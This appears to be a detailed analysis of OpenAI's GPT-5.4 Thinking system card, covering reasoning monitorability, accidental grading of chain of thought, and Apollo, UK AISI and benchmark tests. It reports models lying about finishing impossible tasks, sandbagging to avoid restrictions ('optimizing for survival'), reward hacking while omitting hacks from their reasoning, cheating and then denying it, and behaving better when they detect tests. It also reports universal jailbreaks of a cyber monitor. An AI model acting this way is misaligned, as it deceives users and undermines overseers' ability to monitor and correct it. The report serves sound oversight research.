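The filter can't directly explain the reversal on impossible tasks, because it applies only to intervention tests and those are outcome-property tests. It probably can't directly explain the reversal on agentic misalignment either, since OpenAI's account of that fall does not mention an intervention. Guan and colleagues write that they went back to earlier cards to add results from the "full" suite, so the March results may have covered less of it. However, the March card describes the same 13 evaluations. OpenAI has not explained either reversal.

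### Are the tests at fault?

OpenAI examined the two April falls by hand and concluded that much of the problem lay in the tests. On the memory test, the true negative rate dropped sharply, meaning the monitor raised more false alarms. In many of these cases, the model's reasoning plainly mentioned the memory and appeared to use it, so the monitor flagged it. A second AI model then judged that the final answer showed no bias from the memory, so the flag counted as a mistake. But the flag was correct if the memory changed the answer too subtly for the second model to notice.

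On agentic misalignment, the fall came entirely from Anti-Scheming, while the results on Sabotage and ShadeArena were neutral. OpenAI found that the monitor flagged anything suspicious, while the grader counted only the specific failure the task targeted. They also disagreed in the other direction. For example, when the model attempted misconduct and then admitted it, the monitor might not flag it even though the grader still counted it.

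OpenAI also warned that Anti-Scheming had relatively few positive cases. It didn't give the number, but it only reports such a result when there are at least three. With three cases, one miss would lower the true positive rate from 1.00 to 0.67.

These faults are plausible, but they don't fully explain the drops in score. OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking the same tests, and a fault that affects both models equally lowers both scores. A fault could explain a difference only if GPT-5.4 Thinking triggered it more often, perhaps by mentioning memories that it then mostly ignores. OpenAI doesn't report how often the fault occurred with the older model.

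OpenAI also mentions a simpler explanation, shorter reasoning, but doesn't say how much weight it deserves. GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning was substantially shorter than GPT-5 Thinking's on both Anti-Scheming and Memory, but only slightly shorter across the whole suite. OpenAI's research found that shorter reasoning is generally harder to monitor, so if the model writes less in these situations, the decline in monitorability is real.

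OpenAI became more cautious between the two versions. In March it said it did not believe the model was less monitorable on the health and memory prompts. In April it wrote that a "substantial part" of the memory result may come from the test. It also said it could not fully rule out that the model overstates its use of the hint, which would mislead a monitor too.

The card describes manual checks only where scores had fallen. A faulty grader can raise scores as easily as lower them, but OpenAI doesn't mention a similar check of the near-perfect March result on agentic misalignment, which the revision did not retain.

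OpenAI decided to leave Anti-Scheming and Memory out of future system cards until it has better versions. Dropping scores that may be wrong is sensible, but these are the two tests on which GPT-5.4 Thinking did worst relative to GPT-5 Thinking, so readers can't see whether later models recover. OpenAI has published most of the suite's datasets and the code for calculating g-mean², so other developers can run many of the tests on their own models.

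### Can the model change its reasoning on request?

CoT-Control, the test suite OpenAI released with GPT-5.4, measures whether a model can follow an instruction about its reasoning, such as ending each sentence with a given word, while solving an ordinary benchmark problem.

According to both versions of the card, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instruction in 0.3% of cases where its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI specifies the length because longer reasoning is harder to control, so a model that reasons for longer would otherwise look less able to control its reasoning.

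The model could have followed the instruction in most of its sentences and still produced the low figure. If 10,000 characters make about 100 sentences and one slip counts as failure, a model with an independent 94% chance of complying in each sentence would get through the whole text only about 0.2% of the time.

The models' difficulty following the instruction probably goes beyond occasional slips. OpenAI found that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across the leading models it tested.

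GPT-5.4 Thinking's low score is some evidence against deliberate, sustained disguise, but it doesn't support the launch post's claim that the model lacks the ability to hide its reasoning. A model can omit one important fact without controlling the style of everything it writes, and the test doesn't measure whether it would omit one.

Training can also change a model's written reasoning without any deliberate control by the model. When OpenAI announced CoT-Control, it wrote that low controllability "is not sufficient on its own to guarantee high monitorability", because direct pressure on the reasoning could still damage monitorability. OpenAI added that it did not know why controllability is low or whether it would remain so as models improve.

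Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control over its reasoning than other models. Nobody noticed this when the model came out, because CoT-Control did not exist yet. The low score for GPT-5.4 Thinking therefore describes only one model at one time, and OpenAI is right to keep measuring this control.

### The accidental grading

In the same announcement, OpenAI cited its "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken this commitment while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

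In reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses other AI models as graders, which score transcripts to help determine the reward. By mistake, some graders could see the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so a thought that a grader marked down could have lowered the reward. OpenAI found the mistake with a new automated system that searches training runs for this kind of error. It had also affected GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.3 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5.

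OpenAI used the affected grader on 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (complete training attempts). Redwood Research, an AI safety research group that saw an early draft of OpenAI's report, gives this figure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood's reviewer found it unclear whether the 1.5% refers to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only to the part with the error.

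OpenAI looked for damage in several ways:

- It checked whether graders that saw the reasoning gave different rewards from graders that didn't, and found no easily measurable effect.
- It tracked the monitorability score through the affected stages of training, where the score stayed fairly constant.
- For GPT-5.4 Instant, it repeated the training and found that the score was unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
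- In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning to see how much grading it takes to change the text. The amounts it tried did not change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading reasoning and said it was working on better internal processes.

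Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### What OpenAI's checks could have missed

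Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about the affected models. The remaining concern was that neither the comparison of graders nor the monitorability score would detect a rare but important change.

The review illustrates this with a hypothetical case. Suppose the model wrote in its reasoning that it wanted power for itself in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only in those. They would make up 15 in every million trajectories (1.5% × 0.1%). Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while still having it. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the monitorability score would not change.

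The comparison of graders is too coarse to rule this out. Graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. The reviewer considers it plausible that the difference in instructions alone changes 3% of the scores, in which case a 1% change caused by access to the reasoning could go unnoticed.

Such a small effect could still matter because leading developers do so much reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats the amount as a commercial secret, but the reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens in total. If so, an effect of up to 1% on 1.5% of them would be equivalent to directly grading up to 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability.

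OpenAI's experiments on deliberate grading are good evidence about the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but some properties may change faster than others. The reviewer suggested new experiments to test whether a model stops making rare remarks about bad intentions, which is closer to the real worry.

The reviewer put the chance of this kind of suppression at roughly 3%, and added a question mark to the figure. Even if it occurred, the reviewer thought the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. Losing early evidence that the model had bad goals would be the greater harm. Later models trained partly on GPT-5.4 Thinking's output could also inherit the problem.

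OpenAI's replies are known mainly through the review. OpenAI's staff said they considered the hypothetical case unlikely but could not share their reasons. They also edited their report to answer the reviewer's most important questions. The reviewer still found that several of OpenAI's assurances depended on unpublished evidence, and wrote that the report would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

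The reviewer also cautioned against focusing on this one mistake. Training a model on an earlier model's outputs can pass on unreliable reasoning, and rewarding well-behaved answers can make the reasoning look better behaved too. Either could plausibly have affected GPT-5.4 Thinking's monitorability more than the accidental grading did.

### Google's comparable accident

In October 2026 Google reported a case in which the damage was easy to see. It had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for reward hacking, in a small training run that was not part of any product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

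Cheng quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty very probably caused the drop in mentions.

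Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning alone would have got the trend in hacking backwards. If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that left no trace in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those that did leave a trace would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. Most hacks still left a trace, so a monitor reading the reasoning would have caught many of them.

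The case doesn't show that the same thing happened to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Google's penalty targeted the behaviour that the model stopped mentioning, whereas OpenAI found no clear sign that its graders had reacted to the reasoning. Google's models may also differ from OpenAI's. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more control over their reasoning, which might make it easier for them to learn to leave things out.

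Google's method would still be useful to OpenAI. Google identified the hacks from the solutions themselves, then counted how many were not mentioned in the reasoning at the start and end of training. A similar count for GPT-5.4 Thinking, before and after the affected stage, would test for unmentioned misbehaviour more directly than an average over 13 evaluations. Redwood's review mentions no such count among OpenAI's evidence.

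## Does the model deceive, sabotage or underperform on purpose?

In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking deceived people in about 1% of cases and underperformed on purpose only when it had an explicit reason to. But in about a fifth of samples, its reasoning suggested it knew it was being tested, so it may behave better in these tests than elsewhere. When other researchers gave it chances to cheat at technical tasks, it did so much more often.

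### What Apollo measured

Apollo, which studies scheming, where an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them, tested a near-final version of the model. The text on the results is the same in both versions of the system card.

Apollo counts a behaviour as covert action if the model strategically, not by honest mistake, misrepresents, omits or conceals information that users or developers would consider important. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, such as giving wrong answers on a biology test to avoid restrictions. Sabotage capability is how well the model can damage a project when told to.

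The tests for covert action and sandbagging measure the model's propensity to do these things, while the sabotage tests measure only its capability. A high sabotage score is therefore not evidence that the model is inclined to sabotage anything.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage, or because it is unlikely to try. In February, Apollo warned that GPT-5.3-Codex's skill at sabotage might weaken the first argument. As models become more capable, the case for their safety depends more on propensity tests, which assess how likely a model is to try.

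This table combines Apollo's results from OpenAI's cards of February, March and April 2026:

| Measure | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied about finishing an impossible coding task | 10% | 7% | 29% |
| Sabotage score, average | Not reported | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Sabotage score, best of ten attempts | 0.88 | 0.74 | Not reported |
| Showed awareness of an alignment test (April figures) | 11.7% | 17.3% | 22.1% |
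| Samples with multilingual anomalies in the reasoning | 29.5% | 0.5% | Not reported |

### Lying and underperforming

The 1% deception rate comes from "no-nudge" settings, where presumably nothing in the prompt pushed the model towards deception. OpenAI describes the rate as comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex's and lower than GPT-5.2's. Apollo did not see the model covertly work against its developers, for example by disabling oversight, copying itself elsewhere or protecting its goals from change.

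The model can do worse on particular tasks than an average this low suggests. When Apollo gave GPT-5.4 Thinking an impossible programming task, the model falsely claimed to have completed it in 7% of samples, according to OpenAI's April card. Such lies are mundane, but they matter to anyone who relies on a coding agent and can't check the code.

To test for sandbagging, Apollo compared the model's accuracy on questions with and without an incentive to do badly. Accuracy was six percentage points lower with the incentive, a drop similar to that of earlier models. OpenAI didn't publish the number of questions, so readers can't judge how precise the figure is.

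GPT-5.4 didn't sandbag when it had no explicit goal that a low score would serve. OpenAI reported in February that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged even without such a goal, and that in some cases its reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

Sandbagging could undermine the capability tests behind OpenAI's risk ratings, because a model that underperforms on purpose may get a rating that is too low. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this concern applies to the AI self-improvement rating, the only one of the three below High. Apollo's result is somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI's research tests presumably gave the model no incentive to underperform. However, the transcripts suggest that the model often recognised Apollo's scenario as an evaluation and then decided not to manipulate its performance, so it might decide differently in a test it didn't recognise.

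### How good is it at sabotage?

Apollo's sabotage suite consists of short machine-learning jobs in a closed-off environment. According to the February card, Apollo explicitly tells the model to compromise another AI model by fine-tuning it (training it further). The task might be to insert a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), make the other model underperform on purpose, or set up a channel for secret messages. The highest possible score is 1.00.

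GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 0.56, or 0.74 when Apollo counted the best of ten attempts. The March card lists these scores beside 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex without saying that 0.88 is also a best-of-ten figure. It should therefore be compared with 0.74, which gives a gap of 0.14 rather than the 0.32 a reader might get by comparing it with the average. GPT-5.2 had a best-of-ten score of 0.75 and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.66, so GPT-5.4 Thinking was about level with the general-purpose model it replaced.

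A saboteur who can practise in private and release only the best attempt would perform at about the level of the higher score, while one who has a single chance, with colleagues watching, would be closer to the average.

On several hard tasks, the model beat the human scores Apollo used for comparison, which OpenAI takes as a sign of "meaningful sabotage capability". But real sabotage involves more than carrying out the technical steps, and the tests don't show whether the model could conceal what it had done, get past a monitor or succeed in a large, messy research project.

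### Does the model know it is being tested?

Apollo searched the model's chain of thought for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It found this in 21.3% of samples, a higher rate than for earlier models. The April card reports 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4, counting only moderate or stronger signs that the model thought its alignment was being tested. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but Apollo may have used another version of the model or a different cut-off.

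A model might behave well because it suspects a test. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had that suspicion only in the 21.3% of samples where Apollo could see it, and never deceived anyone in those samples. An overall deception rate of 1% would then mean a rate of about 1.3% in the other samples (1% ÷ 0.787), which is only slightly higher.

But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats visible signs of awareness as a lower bound. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had silently recognised 90% of the tests, the same overall rate would mean 10% deception in the rest. We can't tell from Apollo's figures whether this happened.

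Some experiments support the worry. The same paper cites work in which Anthropic suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, who edited a model's reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested and found that the rate of covert actions changed.

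Other evidence suggests that awareness often makes little difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that such thoughts had only a limited effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. Apollo Research has also changed its mind about part of the evidence from GPT-5, which showed awareness in 14% of samples. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* attributes an apparent link between more awareness and less deception to differences between test scenarios. Within a single scenario, samples with signs of awareness were not consistently more honest than samples without them.

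That removes one reason to think GPT-5 was behaving well for the testers' benefit, but Apollo still couldn't rule out that the model was better aligned in the evaluations than outside them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, an experiment like Anthropic's would be more informative than another count of suspicious remarks, but the card reports no such experiment.

Counting such remarks also requires reasoning that people and monitors can read. GPT-5.3-Codex often mixed non-English words into its reasoning. Apollo found that these words usually made sense as substitutes for English ones but were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops. The share of samples with these anomalies fell from 29.5% to 0.5% with GPT-5.4 Thinking, so its reasoning should be easier to read. (The February card's figure of 0.55% isn't comparable because it is a share of tokens in non-Latin script.)

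### Deception in ordinary use

OpenAI also estimated how often the model deceives ordinary users, by having it write new final replies to real ChatGPT conversations. Models rarely recognise this method as a test, so awareness of being tested is less likely to have affected these results than Apollo's.

The categories come mostly from OpenAI's earlier work on GPT-5. OpenAI added two behaviours it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Asking for an unnecessary confirmation is a minor fault at most, and for an agent that handles payments, asking too often may be safer than asking too rarely.

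The card gives the rates only in a chart. OpenAI judged from them that a very significant increase in misaligned behaviour was unlikely after release. When it later checked its forecasts against real conversations, it found one large error, in the calculator behaviour, which was far more common than forecast.

In April, OpenAI warned that its estimates of deception probably contain meaningful bias, because GPT-5.4 Thinking's regenerated replies and its real replies had different deception rates on the same kind of conversation. It also suspected that removing personal details from conversations causes the grader to flag invented facts where there are none.

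A related test covers work that gives an agent more opportunity to do harm. OpenAI took internal coding sessions, had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue them with simulated tools, and used a monitor to grade any misalignment from 0 to 4. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. The simulated sessions were hard to tell from real ones, since another AI model asked to pick the real session from a pair was right 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

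The monitor correctly rated 97.6% of known level-3 cases. When OpenAI removed the description of a category from the monitor's instructions, it still rated 95% of severe cases level 2 or higher, but fewer than half level 3, where human review mainly begins. The 0.01% rate is therefore better evidence about familiar kinds of misbehaviour than about new ones.

### Independent tests of cheating

The UK AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own hacking tests, where a model searches for a hidden "flag" within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* explains that the institute defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules.

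GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), the highest rate among the five models in the results The Decoder reported. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Nobody had prompted them to cheat. The differences among the OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

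The institute says that a model that cheats does not necessarily intend to deceive. It may simply take the shortest route to the flag. The results on concealment are less comforting. According to The Next Web, most of the models would not admit any wrongdoing when asked afterwards.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates in a test of machine-learning research. The researchers gave seven AI agents data with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on a hidden one. In one task, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up each one's past values instead of learning to predict them. Looking up past values doesn't work for the new users in the hidden test.

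GPT-5.4, running in Codex, produced a solution that the judges classed as reward hacking in 62.2% of runs. When the researchers added a rule against such shortcuts to the prompt, the rate fell to 37.8%. Each figure comes from 90 runs and has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.0% across both conditions, compared with 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, the lowest of the seven agents, and 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest.

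The 62.2% figure is weak evidence of bad intent. Without the added rule, the agent's task was to get the best possible score, and looking up a user's past values is a natural way to do that. The judges could also count a solution as reward hacking even if it came from ordinary optimisation. The 37.8% figure is more troubling because the prompt then included a warning against the shortcut. Every agent except Kimi K2.5 also showed that it recognised the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had marked as reward hacking.

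However, GPT-5.4 responded to the rule more than any other agent. Four of the seven showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more. A clear instruction is therefore worth adding for GPT-5.4, but anyone who needs a trustworthy result should still test that result on data the agent has never seen.

Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI agent evaluation group METR, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR flags possible reward hacks with software and by hand, and human reviewers then decide whether to rescore the runs. An AI-generated news article by Smith puts GPT-5.4's horizon at about 5.7 hours if hacks count as failures and 13 hours if they count as successes. The article is a poor source because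 it relays an observer's figures and misdescribes what METR measures, but the gap shows how much the estimate can depend on the scoring rule.

The problem continued with later models. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It was somewhat reassured by how obvious the misbehaviour was, because more serious problems would then probably be noticed too. The Decoder reported that METR also warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

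GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks. This result is hard to interpret because, on one of the tasks, the model showed signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of samples when it had an incentive to underperform, and in none when it didn't.

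## What does the card leave out?

OpenAI published no safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro and no new evidence of how well the monitor behind its cyber safeguards works. It also reported none of the protections against misalignment that its own framework appears to require when staff widely use a model like GPT-5.4 internally. OpenAI has a reply to each point, most convincing for GPT-5.4 Pro and least convincing for internal use. Details of the GPT-5.4 card come from the web version.

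### GPT-5.4 Pro

The card covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking, although OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day. The two can differ a good deal in ability. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Pro scored 38.0% and Thinking scored 27.1%, according to OpenAI's launch post.

Soon after the launch, two outside safety researchers objected that they could find no public safety test of GPT-5.4 Pro, which they thought was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research. They had discovered the problem by accident, when they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and noticed that Pro did much better. They estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro, which also had no card, was the best model for some dual-use biology tasks for about two months.

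They were concerned because outsiders use published scores to judge how fast the risks are growing, and the scores of the most capable system were missing. They did not argue that GPT-5.4 Pro was dangerous, and they considered a catastrophe highly unlikely, largely because OpenAI runs classifiers around its models.

The researchers later corrected part of their case. Pro is probably GPT-5.4 Thinking with more computation at answer time, used to produce several lines of reasoning and select the best, rather than a separate model. The practice was also older than they had realised. When OpenAI released o3-pro, it referred readers to the o3 card because both used the same underlying model. For GPT-5 Pro, it called the safety results for GPT-5 Thinking "strong proxies" and did not repeat most of the tests.

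The reasoning behind this is sensible up to a point. If a model is safe whatever software a customer builds around it, it should also be safe inside OpenAI's own software. A customer can already get fairly close to Pro by asking GPT-5.4 Thinking the same question many times and having a model pick the best answer.

But this works only if the tests measure what the model can do with that kind of help, and some do that better than others. Cyber Range counts a single success in 16 attempts as a pass, which gives the model as much credit as if it could always pick the best of 16 attempts. (Pro might also choose the best option at each step of a long attack, which separate attempts don't reproduce.) By contrast, OpenAI scored two of its three tests of AI research, Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA), on single attempts.

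GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 4.16% of the OPQA problems. If all the problems were equally hard, and Pro made eight attempts at each and always recognised a correct answer, Pro would score about 29%. The real figure would probably be much lower, because repeated attempts tend to fail on the same problems and a model can't always tell which of its answers is right. Still, a result for Pro was most likely to matter in self-improvement, the only category in which OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 Thinking below High. Biology and cybersecurity were already rated High, so only evidence of Critical capability could have raised those ratings.

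OpenAI made an exception to its practice for GPT-5 Pro and ran the biology tests on it too, because extra computation can raise scores and GPT-5 Thinking was already near the High threshold. OpenAI had less reason to test GPT-5.4 Pro on those grounds, because it did not think GPT-5.4 Thinking was just short of High in any category.

The GPT-5.4 card includes none of this reasoning. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, had complained about the same omission with o3-pro, arguing that if OpenAI considered a full assessment unnecessary, it should say so. A sentence like the one in the GPT-5 card would have addressed his complaint but not that of Mowshowitz, who wanted to see o3-pro's results on the charts.

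GPT-5.4 Thinking's scores are also a less certain proxy for Pro's behaviour than for its ability. A system that selects among several answers might choose a full reply over a refusal, or the reverse, and Thinking's scores don't show which. OpenAI could have checked this with little extra testing by running a sample of the refusal tests on Pro.

### Cyber safeguards in the February and March cards

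OpenAI gave much more evidence about its cyber safeguards in the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it published four weeks before the one for GPT-5.4:

| Subject | GPT-5.3-Codex, February | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Described | Refers back to February |
| Categories of risky request | Described | Repeated |
| Refusal tests | New scores | New scores |
| Accuracy of the monitor | Recall and precision | No figures |
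| Red-teaming of the monitor | 3,526 hours | None reported |
| Government testing | US and UK institutes | None reported |
| Tests by Irregular and Apollo | New results | New results |
| Blocks on single messages for ZDR customers | Not described | Described, without test results |
| Remaining risks | A list, with reasons for accepting them | No list |
| Monitoring of internal use | Described, with its limits | Refers back to February |

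Both cards are public summaries of longer internal reports, so OpenAI may have run tests in March that it did not publish.

Some of the omissions hardly matter. The threat model, for example, describes what attackers might want and where a model could help them, and neither was likely to change in four weeks.

OpenAI can also argue that the February evidence still applied because GPT-5.4 inherited most of its safeguards from GPT-5.3-Codex. The red-teaming had tested the monitor, which is separate from the model that writes the replies. OpenAI had already relied on this separation in February. The red-teamers had worked with GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI judged that a newer model might change some results but probably not significantly.

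That defence covers only the parts that stayed the same. For some zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, OpenAI now blocked flagged messages instead of switching to a weaker model, so a mistaken flag had a different effect. The number of mistaken blocks depends on the classifiers' confidence threshold, but OpenAI published neither that threshold nor an error rate for the blocks.

The February red-teaming provides some evidence here, because the test version of the monitor did block messages. It is less relevant to surfaces without ZDR, where OpenAI relied on acting against accounts afterwards. Neither card reports how often this enforcement catches a persistent attacker or how long it takes.

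The March card also has no update on the weaknesses OpenAI had already disclosed. The February red-teamers had found six complete universal jailbreaks, each of which got past the monitor on all six test requests, and the UK AI Security Institute had developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI promised to fix the gaps its red-teamers had found. This omission is harder to excuse than the missing threat model, since a short progress report would not have required a new test.

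GPT-5.4 was a general-purpose model, so it also had a much larger audience than GPT-5.3-Codex. Safeguards that work for programmers may fail in different ways with students, office workers and the customers of other companies' apps. A failure rate that is tolerable in a small product can also produce many more failures in a large one.

Neither card includes separate results for the monitor during native computer use, so its effectiveness there is also uncertain. A model that operates a browser can carry out part of an attack through clicks and keystrokes that may look harmless one at a time.

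The new refusal scores and results from Irregular and Apollo are useful evidence about the model, but they don't show whether the monitor and the blocks would stop someone who got past the model's refusals. The inheritance argument justifies a shorter card, but not the absence of any test result for the one new safeguard.

### The risk inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff also use its models for their own work, where an agent may have access to the company's code, research or security systems. A misaligned agent might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control.

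OpenAI gives this risk one paragraph in the GPT-5.4 card. Its argument runs as follows:

1. A model with High cybersecurity capability has one of the skills it would need to get past the company's internal controls.
2. To succeed, it would also need a tendency to attempt such a thing and other abilities, such as long-range autonomy.
3. OpenAI had no evidence yet that GPT-5.4 Thinking had either the tendency or the autonomy.
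4. The risk was still a reason to improve internal safeguards before more capable models arrived.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI has no direct test of this. In February it acknowledged that it lacked robust evaluations and a threshold, and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. The March card still mentions TerminalBench but omits that acknowledgment.

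OpenAI's other evidence in March came from observing models similar to GPT-5.4 Thinking, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, in use inside the company. These models had shown a limited ability to stay coherent and keep pursuing a goal. But GPT-5.4 Thinking had done much better than GPT-5.3-Codex in Irregular's long hacking scenarios, so observations of the older model are weak evidence that the newer one has the same limits.

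OpenAI's conclusion may still have been right, since Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute found clear limits to what GPT-5.4 Thinking could do in long operations.

The larger weakness is that OpenAI did not rate autonomy as cautiously as cybersecurity. It had no reliable test of autonomy and took the lack of evidence as reassuring.

The two questions also overlap, because one of the two routes to High in cybersecurity, automating whole attacks, is close to the framework's example of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could reply that a model can reach High by the other route, or that a person might still direct an automated attack. But in February OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out High-level automation of end-to-end operations by GPT-5.3-Codex. That makes it hard to be confident that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy to carry out an attack.

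### What the framework requires

The dispute depends on one table in the Preparedness Framework, which lists the risks and safeguards for each capability level in separate columns. For High capability in cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear only in the risk column.

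On a plain reading, the High rating is enough to trigger the requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary, interprets cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind. It welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use but says the safeguards sections are too vague about the level of assurance to commit OpenAI to much.

In the February card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber capability alone was enough to require the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when a model also has long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions.

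The table's structure gives OpenAI's reading some support. The risk column describes two dangers, that attackers could scale up their operations and that a model could escape OpenAI's own controls. Protections against misalignment mainly address the second, the one that depends on autonomy. The heading of the safeguards column also describes the safeguards as "risk-specific".

However, a safeguard can be worth requiring before every condition for the harm is present, especially when the company can't measure one of them. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement takes effect only when OpenAI decides that a model has an ability it has no robust test for, which makes the commitment much weaker than it looks in the table.

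OpenAI had some protection in place. By February it had been monitoring internally deployed models for five months, and the system covered all internal Codex use through its standard software. But the system reviewed activity after it had happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. If the plain reading is correct, monitoring alone would not have met the requirement.

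The same question applied to GPT-5.4 a month later. OpenAI had not yet revised the framework, and the GPT-5.4 card does not repeat the note about the framework's ambiguous wording. It also doesn't say how widely staff were using GPT-5.4 Thinking, which a reader would need to know to judge whether the deployment counted as "large-scale".

### Did OpenAI break California's law?

Until 2026, departing from the framework would mainly have damaged OpenAI's reputation. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January, requires major AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

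In February the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the law's first test and penalties could run into millions of dollars.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the company's full testing process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. The company based its conclusion about autonomy on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

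Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The last point is the hardest for OpenAI to answer. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, says SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI could have amended its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, or again before GPT-5.4. Instead, it explained the narrower meaning in the card for the model that this meaning would exempt.

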